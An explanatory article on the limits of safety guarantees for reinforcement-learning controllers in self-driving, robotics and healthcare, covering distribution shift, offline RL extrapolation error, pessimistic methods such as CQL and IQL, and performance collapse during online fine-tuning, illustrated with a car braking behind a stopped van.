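# Safety limits of reinforcement-learning controllers in self-driving, robotics and healthcare

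## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and what would it mean to guarantee its safety?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of actions. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. In most other machine learning, people supply the right answer for each training example. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as RL's two distinguishing features. An RL controller is the rule that training produces, usually a neural network, which takes in sensor readings or patient measurements and outputs an action such as a steering angle, a joint position or a drug dose.

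The controller learns this rule through training, which makes it useful for tasks too intricate for hand-written rules. But nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do in a situation that the training left out. A claim that the controller is safe therefore needs support from outside the network, and the claim must be precisely defined before anyone can judge that support.

### A car behind a stopped van

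The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the formal model for problems such as controlling a car that is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a stopped van 40 metres ahead. At each time step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

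Here the state includes the gap and the speed. In this model, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so it should also include the road surface. If the car's sensors do not register ice, the state is incomplete, and the controller cannot learn from it to tell an icy approach from a dry one, however much it trains. The actions are to keep speed, brake gently or brake hard. Sutton and Barto leave the level of detail open, so the designer could instead define the actions as tyre torques or choices of route. For the reward, suppose the car earns 1 point for each second at full speed, loses 4 for braking hard and loses 100 for a collision.

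The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less future rewards count than immediate ones. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, and the one after by γ². The *value function* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With one decision per second and γ = 0.9, keeping speed for a second and then braking hard is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6. Braking gently at once, at 3 m/s², stops the car after 37.5 metres and incurs no penalty, so its value is 0 and it is the better action. The value of keeping speed also depends on what the policy does next. If the policy never brakes, the car hits the van in the third second, and the value drops to 1 + 0.9 − 81 = −79.1.

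Two of these design choices, the discount factor and the collision penalty, directly affect safety. At ten decisions per second, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 shrinks the penalty for a collision three seconds away to about 4 points, no worse than one episode of hard braking, while γ = 0.99 leaves it at 74. The size of the penalty determines how much progress is needed to offset a given risk of collision. Here, a 1 percent chance of an immediate collision lowers the expected reward by one point, exactly what a second of progress earns. Raising the penalty helps only if someone knows how far to raise it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low, and found that a penalty in the reward worked about as well as an explicit limit when they chose its weight well. The right weight depended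 heavily on the task, and they knew of no way to pick it in advance. Much safety research therefore keeps the reward for the task and states the safety requirement as a separate constraint.

### From recorded data to deployment

An untrained controller that learned to brake on a public road would crash while learning, so training starts elsewhere, for example with recorded experience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, defines the goal of offline RL as learning near-optimal policies from previously collected data, with no new interaction. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each entry in the data holds a state, an action, the reward, the next state and a flag for the end of the episode. The policy that chose the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*, which for the car is that of the human drivers. Offline RL can do more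 than imitate these drivers because it can combine parts of different drives, such as one driver's early lift off the accelerator and another's smooth stop, even if nobody in the data did both in one drive.

The other source is a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but it may not match the real world accurately. Jeen (2024) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that simulators learned from data are only approximately correct, and can be badly wrong in situations the data doesn't cover.

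After this first stage, engineers may fine-tune the policy online, letting it act in the real environment and training it further on the experience it collects. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this step by noting that a policy pre-trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment. It adds that fine-tuning can itself make performance worse, and that results vary by algorithm, settings and environment. Finally, engineers deploy the policy, either frozen or still learning.

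The three sectors use this pipeline differently. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) report in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* that most learning in robotics still takes place entirely in a simulator or on fixed demonstrations. They carried out more than 100 training runs on physical machines: an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged walker and a remote-controlled race car that has to park at speed. A person reset the robot by hand after each episode. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid and a small drone wholly in simulation, with randomised disturbances to prepare them for the real world, then ran the policies on hardware with no further training. Fine-tuning on hardware is tolerable in a laboratory because a bad episode usually requires only a reset or a repair.

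Letting a controller keep learning after deployment has greater drawbacks on public roads. Developers mostly improve driving policies in simulation and release them as fixed versions. The robotaxi operator Waymo, for example, trains by RL in a simulator and deploys a new version only after a safety review, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Vehicle approval also favours fixed versions. Draft United Nations guidance of November 2023, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates to AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. A car that changed its own braking policy after approval would be hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

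Clinical policies are almost always fixed and advisory. They are trained on patient records, where the behaviour policy is that of the clinicians who treated the patients, and nobody may give patients arbitrary doses to fill gaps in the data. The trained policy recommends a dose and a clinician decides what to give. Some of the risk therefore no longer depends on the controller alone, but safety is harder to guarantee because the outcome also depends on when clinicians follow the advice and when they override it.

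### Three kinds of shift

Every stage of the pipeline relies on some likeness between training and use. The probability of any particular run of events shows where the likeness can fail:

Pr(run) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here ρ describes the situations where runs start, p describes how the world responds to actions, and π is the policy. If any of the three changes, the runs encountered in use will differ from those in the training data.

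A change in ρ is a shift in the situations the controller encounters. For example, the data might contain thousands of daytime approaches to stopped vans on straight roads, but the car then encounters a fire engine parked across two lanes at night.

A change in p is a shift in the world's dynamics, which *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark for testing RL methods, defines as a changed response to the same state and the same executed action. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the car, still travelling at 15 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, needs 56 metres to stop. Gentle braking, the best action a moment ago, now ends in a collision, and so does hard braking.

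The third shift comes from the trained policy acting differently from the drivers in the data, and it can happen even if the world stays the same. If those drivers began to brake 60 metres from the van, a reward for progress favours braking later, so the trained policy might wait until 40 metres. The data would then contain few or no examples of a car at full speed that close to the van. Offline training can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Small differences between the policies also compound, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities at each step. If each action in a run is 1.05 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the whole run is more than eleven times as likely after 50 steps.

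Much of the offline RL literature calls this third case a distribution shift, but *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for changes in the mechanisms that generate the experience, and treats a policy's departure from its data as a problem of coverage. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Recordings from winter roads would help a controller handle ice but would do little for a policy that brakes later than any recorded driver.

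In practice the shifts occur together. According to As and colleagues, a simulator-trained robot meets real dynamics that change the result of familiar actions and also carry it into states it rarely visited in training. The car on ice meets both shifts when it slides to within ten metres of the van at a speed no recorded driver had there. More detailed classifications also cover faults inside the machine, such as the corrupted observations and the delays between decision and execution included in *RobustRLlib*. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay, and gentle braking had only 2.5 metres to spare.

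Calling a controller "robust" means little without naming the shift, because a controller that copes with one shift may fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and in their own small grid-world experiments, that the ranking of methods changed depending on which component shifted, and that no method was always best.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement with four parts: a specification of what counts as a violation, the assumptions under which the proof holds, a probability, and a time span. For the car, the guarantee might be that if the brakes can slow it by at least 5 m/s², the sensors are accurate to within a metre and the van stays still (assumptions), the car will keep at least two metres from the van (specification) with probability 0.999 during one approach (time span).

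The time span is the easiest part of a safety guarantee to overlook. If the chance of a violation is one in a thousand on each approach, and approaches are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand approaches is about 63 percent. A city car could make a thousand approaches in a few months.

Mestres and colleagues, for example, specify a set of safe states, such as those in which a humanoid robot's base stays above a given height. They require the robot to remain in this set at every step of an episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for failure. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, every policy in a series of K updates satisfies this requirement up to an error margin. Here δ̄ is a second allowance, for unlucky samples in a single update. At δ̄ = 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to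 one half after 500 updates, so a long training run needs a much smaller δ̄. The proof assumes, among other things, a cap on the size of each update and a minimum number of trial runs, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. They acknowledge that their robot experiments used fewer trial runs than required, so the good behaviour of their humanoid and drone is experimental evidence and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

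### On average, probably, never

Guarantees also differ in how much harm they permit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to formulate a safety constraint, which fall roughly into three levels of strength.

The weakest guarantee, and one of the most popular, is safety on average: the expected total damage per episode stays below a limit. Individual episodes can still exceed that limit, as *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a toy problem. At each step, the controller either stops or takes an action that earns one point and does one unit of damage. Under an average limit of five units, the best policy takes the action with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is then exactly five units, but about a third of episodes end with more than five and one in six with ten or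 more. In a hospital, an average limit on minutes of low blood glucose would permit a long and dangerous episode in one patient if the others had few such minutes.

Safety with probability 1 − δ limits the share of episodes that contain any violation, but not how bad those episodes are. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore ensures that at least 99 percent of episodes are wholly safe, while a limit of five gives no such guarantee. Mestres and colleagues used this inequality in their experiments because training directly for wholly safe episodes tended to stall.

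"Never unsafe" means that the constraint holds at every step with probability 1. This is the natural requirement for a car, but it is the hardest to meet because the assumptions have to exclude every case in which the controller could fail. If braking never falls below 5 m/s², the car needs at most 22.5 metres to stop, so a rule that starts full braking at 25 metres always stops it in time. On ice, braking is weaker than the proof assumes, so the car hits the van even though the proof is correct. How much we can trust such a guarantee therefore depends on the evidence for its assumptions.

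### Why a test score is not a guarantee

A high average reward in testing can hide rare disasters, for the same reason that an average limit can. Counting collisions is better, but even a thousand independent test approaches without a collision are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true collision rate as high as about three per thousand. That bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use, and a shift in those conditions breaks that assumption.

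The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that scenario tests of road vehicles give assurance more readily for common situations than for rare ones, where data are scarce. Manufacturers may also tune their systems to known scenarios, so the ITF recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. A test score applies only to the policy that was tested, and further fine-tuning produces a different, untested policy.

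## Why does a controller trained on recorded data fail in situations the data did not cover?

Offline RL can only do better than the people in its recordings by comparing the actions they took with actions they did not take, but the data don't include outcomes for many of those untried actions. The value network still estimates a value for each of them. When an estimate is far too high, training steers the policy towards that action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error* and showed that it can ruin a policy even when data are plentiful.

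### How one wrong value spreads

Most offline methods learn the value function through the *Bellman update*, which corrects the value of one step using the estimated value of the next. For each recorded step, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Each recorded transition contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, but not the next action a′. The Q-learning update chooses a′ by taking the maximum estimated value over every action available in s′, including actions nobody took there.

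If every recorded driver approaching the stopped van at 15 metres per second starts to brake gently at 60 metres, the data contain thousands of examples of gentle braking at that distance and none of keeping speed. The network's estimate for gentle braking there is therefore close to its true value of 0. For keeping speed, the network extrapolates from inputs that look similar, many of them stretches of open road where keeping speed earned high rewards, and its estimate might be 8. One record shows a driver who keeps speed at 75 metres, earns 1 point and reaches 60 metres at the next decision, one second later. With γ = 0.9, the target for that record becomes 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, although braking at 60 metres, as the drivers did, gives only 1. The error has now reached a state and action that the data cover well, and later updates carry it further back along the road.

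A policy that follows these values keeps its speed when the van is 60 metres away. If it makes the same misjudgement at 45, 30 and 15 metres, the car hits the van after four seconds, and the true value of keeping speed at 60 metres is about −70 instead of the estimated 8. A controller learning by trial and error in a simulator would try the action, crash and lower its estimate. A controller trained offline gets no new experience to correct the estimate, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out.

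Experiments on a simulated one-legged hopping robot demonstrated the problem using DDPG, a standard RL algorithm for continuous actions. One agent acted in the simulator while a second learned only from the first agent's records. Both trained on identical data for a million steps, yet the second did far worse in every trial. Adding noise to the recorded agent's actions to give the dataset wide coverage did not solve the problem. An agent trained only on a million recorded steps from a fully trained expert also failed to learn the task. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took because it estimated their values to be higher, and its estimates diverged.

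### Why the maximum selects the errors

Even if extrapolation errors average zero across actions, taking the maximum estimated value tends to produce an overestimate. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates, which the Bellman update uses, is on average 1.54 too high. With two actions the excess would be 0.56, and with a hundred it would be 2.51. A controller choosing a steering angle or a set of joint torques has far more than a hundred options, but similar options tend to have similar errors, which limits the growth of the overestimate.

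The excess then accumulates. If each update adds an error b, the total at a discount factor of 0.99 is b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + …, which approaches b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b. With b = 1.54, values are 154 too high. If the reward is at most 1 point per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the estimate exceeds any achievable total. This is the worst case, in which the error recurs at every step. If the policy soon returns to well-recorded situations, the sum stops growing early.

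Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward is less reliable when some actions have far fewer records than others. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a problem with a single decision, where the estimate for each action is the average of its recorded rewards. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an average over N records has an error with standard deviation 1/√N. Suppose ten actions are equally good, but nine have 100 records each and the tenth has only one. The tenth action then has the highest estimate about 44 percent of the time, largely because it has so little data, and when it does, its estimate is about 0.9 too high on average.

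Jeen found the same pattern in a simulated maze. As the dataset shrank and its quality fell, the algorithm predicted higher values, but its policies still earned low returns. A high predicted value can therefore be a sign of missing data.

### Imitation drifts off course

*Behaviour cloning* avoids the maximum. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, so it needs no rewards or value function. It still has a coverage problem, because the policy learns from states the expert reached but in use encounters states that result from its own driving. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has less data and makes larger errors.

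Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds that show how much this matters. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If a policy π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε *on the states the expert visits*, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per decision and T = 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the extra cost can be as high as 1,000. That is also the largest total cost possible, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time. The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T further steps. If the first mistake put the car off course for good,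 the car would be off course for an average of about 368 of the 1,000 steps. The bound is tight in the sense that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some problems.

The second bound starts from a different error rate. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε *on the states that the policy itself visits*, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 1,000. If recovery adds up to five units, u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 5. But when a single wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, u can be as large as T, which brings the limit back to 1,000.

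Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to obtain a low error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. The first policy learns from expert demonstrations. It then drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. The training set comes to include the off-centre positions and late approaches that the policy produces, and the action that recovers from each. The method requires an expert who can label any state on request, and it requires letting an imperfect policy drive, which for cars suggests using a simulator.

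In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to two camera-based driving models, TransFuser and VaVAM, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The expert was a second policy, trained by RL in a simpler simulator. On 441 held-out scenes, TransFuser's driving score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 percent and VaVAM's from 3.9 to 37.1 percent. Further cloning of human drives reduced TransFuser's average deviation from the human path over three seconds from 4.34 to 0.60 metres but halved its driving score, to 12.8 percent. The same cloning raised VaVAM's score to 25.2 percent. With training on each model's own states, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.6 to 13.5 percent for VaVAM but rose from 10.2 to 23.4 percent for TransFuser.

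Foster, Block and Misra later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), that the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to the number of time steps, T, rather than T², if the policy trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving low probability to the expert's action. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the class of candidate policies contains the expert's policy, and that one set of parameters serves all time steps. If the expert acts partly at random, growth in proportion to T² is in general unavoidable.

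Robots and cars have a further problem: actions such as steering angles are continuous, so a learned policy never matches the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some such systems, the ratio of the error in use to the error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. This happens even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances. The theorem covers every learned policy that is smooth and deterministic, or that adds random noise from the same distribution in every state. It also applies to offline RL if the data come only from the expert.

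It is less clear how often real robots come near this worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues identify one way to avoid it, *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but they attribute part of its success to other causes, including an effect like averaging over several models. In the experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that stiff, lightly damped low-level motor control amplifies a cloned policy's errors, so the policy with the lowest prediction error may not be the one that fails least.

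### Keeping the policy close to its data

The main remedies in offline RL make the policy less likely to choose actions that the data do not support. Researchers call this *pessimism*, and the methods differ in where they apply it.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps the controller's actions close to those in the recordings. A generative model trained on the recordings proposes actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. A second network can adjust each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. In tests on simulated robots, it matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, including one where the recorded agent acted at random 30 percent of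 the time. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simplified version, with a finite table of states and actions, finds the best policy the data can support, assuming deterministic outcomes, complete recorded runs, and standard conditions on sampling and learning rates.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the choice of actions open but lowers their estimated values. To the usual training error it adds a penalty, multiplied by a weight α:

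log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action), with the sum over all actions a

In the car's state at 60 metres, the estimates are 8 for keeping speed, 0 for gentle braking (the recorded action) and −4 for hard braking. The penalty is almost exactly 8, nearly all of it due to keeping speed. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering that estimate, and the data contain no record that would raise it again. The estimate for gentle braking stays near 0 because training also fits it to the recorded data. With a large enough α, the learned value function underestimates, on average, what the policy will earn. Jeen added a similar penalty to another RL algorithm and tested it on maze data with every leftward move removed. The original algorithm overvalued the missing moves and reached neither of two targets, while the version with the penalty reached both.

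Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published by Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman target with a second function, V(s′), fitted only to actions in the data. At a setting of 0.9, the fit penalizes an estimate below a recorded action's value nine times as heavily as one above it by the same amount. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, an ordinary fit gives the average, 5, but this fit gives 9. V thus comes close to the value of the best recorded action. The policy is then trained by a weighted form of cloning, which copies recorded actions more strongly the better they did.

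This caution can make all three methods miss good actions. If no recorded driver steered around a stopped van, a pessimistic policy will tend to reject the manoeuvre even when it is the only safe one. If all the recorded actions in some state were poor, the policy has only poor actions to copy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, with data from a single behaviour policy, the offline algorithms of the time failed to outperform that policy. Developers must also choose how pessimistic to make the method, and value estimates that training has pushed too low can contribute to the drop in performance at the start of online fine-tuning.

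These methods compare actions in recorded states, so they help the policy stay within the data. They do not reliably protect it once ice or a fault has put the car in an unrecorded state, because BCQ's generative model and CQL's penalised values are then extrapolating too.

### What a pessimistic guarantee assumes

Offline guarantees need a precise version of the statement that the data cover enough. A 2021 paper also called *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Foster, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, uses the most common one, *concentrability*. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that shows state s with action a, and let ν(s, a) be the probability that some policy is in that state and takes that action at some given time step. Concentrability requires a finite constant C such that

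ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every state, every action, every time step and every possible policy. With C = 16, a combination that some policy would reach 1 percent of the time must make up at least one record in 1,600. The condition is demanding because it ranges over all policies, including terrible ones.

Pessimism allows a weaker condition. Jin and colleagues consider tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm estimates the Bellman update from the data and subtracts an uncertainty term Γ(s, a) from every value before choosing actions. Their theorem bounds how much less the resulting policy earns, on average, than the best possible policy π*:

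loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ(s, a) over the H steps that π* would take

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the recorded rewards and next states must follow the same probabilities as the world where the policy will run, although whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way. Second, Γ must be a valid error bar, meaning that with probability at least 1 − ξ it exceeds the error of the estimated update for all states, actions and steps at once. The bound then also holds with probability at least 1 − ξ.

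The sum includes only steps on the best policy's path, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not increase it. If Γ is 0.01 at each of 100 steps along that path, the learned policy scores at most 2 points below the best policy, out of a possible 100. If ten of those steps lack data and Γ is 5 at each of them, the bound exceeds 100 and no longer guarantees anything, because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

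Jin and colleagues compute a valid Γ by adding a stronger assumption, the *linear MDP*, in which the expected reward and the next-state probabilities are both linear in a known set of features. If the data also cover the best policy's path well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. No algorithm can do better, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

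This theorem concerns average reward, so it does not limit the number of collisions unless the reward accounts for them correctly. Its first assumption also fails when the world's dynamics change, for example when a road ices over.

### Why a good network is not enough

A sufficiently expressive network may not make up for thin data. In supervised learning, well-spread data and a model class that contains the right answer are usually enough. In RL, the corresponding condition on the model class is *realizability*, which means that the network can represent the true value function.

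Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that good features and broad data do not guarantee accurate value estimates from a practical number of samples. Their result holds under two assumptions that favor the learner. First, for every policy and time step, the true value function is an exact linear combination of d known features. Second, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and at every time step the data spread over the features as evenly as possible (the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is 1/d, the highest value it can have). Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares estimates the values accurately when there is only one decision. With H decisions, for any algorithm there is a problem that meets both assumptions but requires the algorithm to use on the order of (d/2)^H samples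 to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For ten features and 20 decisions, (d/2)^H is about 95 trillion. The requirement grows this quickly because the Bellman update can multiply the error at each step back in time.

These data cover every feature but not necessarily every state. Stronger coverage would not guarantee a good policy either, as the 2021 *Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows. For any number of states S ≥ 9 and any discount factor γ between 1/2 and 1, it constructs a family of problems with two actions and at most S states. The learner knows that the value function of every policy is one of two candidates, and the data satisfy concentrability, the stronger coverage condition, with C ≤ 16. Yet any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples ends up far from the best policy in at least one problem of the family. Because S can be arbitrarily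 large, no fixed amount of data is enough for all such problems. The construction relies on data from states that no policy can reach, which mislead the learner about the states that matter. A second theorem gives a similar result for data that real policies collected, though there the number of samples needed may instead be exponential in C or in 1/(1 − γ).

Both results describe worst cases, and many practical problems are easier, but the results rule out any general guarantee that relies only on a good network and broad data. The positive results also assume a condition such as *completeness*, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the network's class gives another function in the class. Linear MDPs satisfy this condition, so the bound of Jin and colleagues does not contradict the lower bounds. But adding one function to the class can destroy completeness, so a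 bigger network does not necessarily help, and the condition is hard to verify for a neural network driving on a real road.

### Why dangerous states are missing

If the car starts 40 metres from the van at full speed and the policy never brakes, the car is certain to be 10 metres away, still at full speed, after two seconds. Concentrability with C = 16 would therefore require at least one record in 16 to show a car keeping speed in that position. No collection of ordinary driving contains that many such records, and producing them would be dangerous.

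Competent people avoid dangerous situations, so the more skilled the people being recorded, the less data there is on what happens near an accident. Collecting more of the same data helps slowly or not at all. If one in a million approaches to a van becomes dangerous, ten million recorded approaches contain about ten examples. Most of those drivers will have braked hard, so the data contain almost no examples of steering around the van. The estimated values of the alternatives to braking then rest on one record or none. These estimates have the largest errors, and a controller that picks the action with the highest estimate is likely to pick one that is overestimated.

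Medical records have similar gaps because doctors do not give every treatment to every kind of patient. Statistical methods for learning treatment rules often assume *positivity*, meaning that a patient with any given history has some chance of receiving each treatment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *POLAR* that clinical guidelines and physicians' preferences often violate this assumption. If doctors always treat a certain kind of severely ill patient, the records contain no outcomes for such patients without treatment. This is one reason to distrust sepsis policies that under-treat the sickest patients. Zhang and colleagues subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward for treatments that the records cover poorly. The penalty discourages the policy from choosing those treatments but cannot supply the missing outcomes.

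Engineers can deliberately fill some gaps in the data. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning avoids severe compounding error if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert's actions steer the system back to it. A robotics laboratory can collect such data by pushing a robot arm off course while a person corrects it, and a car developer can do the same in simulation.

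A controller with explicit safety limits still needs such data, because it must also learn to estimate the cost of unsafe events. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that incomplete coverage biases these estimates, making policies either unsafe or needlessly cautious. Deleting unsafe runs from the data stops a policy that imitates the data from copying them, but they warn that it often discards high-reward behaviour too. It also removes the few records that show which actions lead to a crash.

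## Why can safety get worse when the controller starts learning online?

Online fine-tuning can supply data missing from the offline dataset, but in many experiments the policy gets worse as soon as fine-tuning starts. During that phase, it acts in the real environment with less skill than the version its developers tested. Much of this decline comes from the pessimism that kept the offline policy close to its data.

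### How pessimism undoes a good policy

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, pre-trained policies with four offline methods on a camera-based pick-and-place task. All four reached a normalised return of about 0.5. Three then improved slowly online. The fourth, CQL, which lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, lost much of its performance and needed extensive online interaction to regain it. The recovery coincided with a rise in its value estimates to their true range.

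CQL can make all of its value estimates too low. Suppose the pre-trained car prefers gentle braking, which has a true value of 0 but an estimate of −10, and every other action has a lower estimate. While exploring, the car brakes hard and stops safely, so training raises the estimate for hard braking towards its true value of −4. Hard braking now looks better than gentle braking. The same can happen with swerving so close to the van that the car hits it one time in 20, which has a true value of −5 because the car earns nothing the other 19 times. The policy drifts towards actions worse than the one it started with until the estimate for gentle braking rises too.

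Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) stops the penalty from pushing values below those of a reference policy μ, usually the behaviour policy. It replaces Q(s, a) in CQL's penalty with the larger of Q(s, a) and V^μ(s), the value of following μ from state s. If half the recorded drivers braked gently and half braked hard, V^μ is −2. When the estimate for gentle braking is at least −2, neither hard braking nor the close swerve looks better than gentle braking once its own estimate is accurate. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks.

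However, calibration does not correct for luck. Ten close swerves in a row all succeed about 60 percent of the time, and the estimate for swerving would then be near 0, higher than the estimate for the safer action.

### Unlearning, forgetting and the warm-up

Cal-QL keeps mixing recorded data into online training, which takes a lot of computation with large datasets and slows later learning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested fine-tuning without the recorded data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0 percent at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered, but struggled to improve on its pre-trained performance.

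*Unlearning* here means a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, whether or not the policy later recovers. *Forgetting* means that fine-tuning damages the pre-trained policy so badly that recovery becomes nearly impossible.

The collapse starts in the update target, r + γQ(s′, a′). Online experience includes states and actions missing from the recordings, and pessimistic training has given these low values. For example, a car that brakes slightly later than any recorded driver might reach a state with an estimated value of −20, although it can still stop gently from there. The target for the action that led there becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18, when the true value is 0. A later update gives the action before it a target of −16.2. If training also keeps CQL's penalty, the estimate of −20 falls further because few online records counteract the penalty, and the targets fall with it.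 Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". The policy loses what it had learned before the values recover.

Developers can miss the problem if they track only ordinary training statistics, such as the value function's error on new data. As the share of recorded data in each update fell from 25 percent to zero, that error stayed small, while the error on the recorded data grew sharply.

Their remedy, Warm-start RL, first runs the frozen offline policy for 5,000 steps and records the results. Training then starts from these records, using a standard online algorithm without pessimism. This way, the value function can adjust to the states the policy actually visits before the policy moves away from them. Without the warm-up, results in three environments were worse or much more variable. Using 5,000 steps from the old dataset instead also worked less well.

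On a real robot arm that inserts a block with pegs into a frame, Warm-start RL raised successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 trials in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A method that learned from scratch with the same recordings had no successes after 50 minutes. But Warm-start RL unlearned at first in the benchmark tasks, and Zhou and colleagues think some unlearning may be unavoidable where a small change in action can cause a large change in return, as it can when a car brakes near a van.

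### Newer methods

Later work has found limits to both methods. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), Cal-QL made policies worse on two simulated kitchen tasks where the original experiments had reported improvement. The new tests used different datasets and a binary reward. A more informative reward reduced the drop in one set-up and produced a gain in another. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), a paper on learning on physical robots, notes that Warm-start RL depends on the quality of its offline data.

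The length of the warm-up also doesn't reliably predict whether fine-tuning will work. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) discards the pessimistic value function and starts with a new one. Warm-up length made little difference as long as the new value function guided the policy during the warm-up. Without this guidance, a longer warm-up led to worse fine-tuning.

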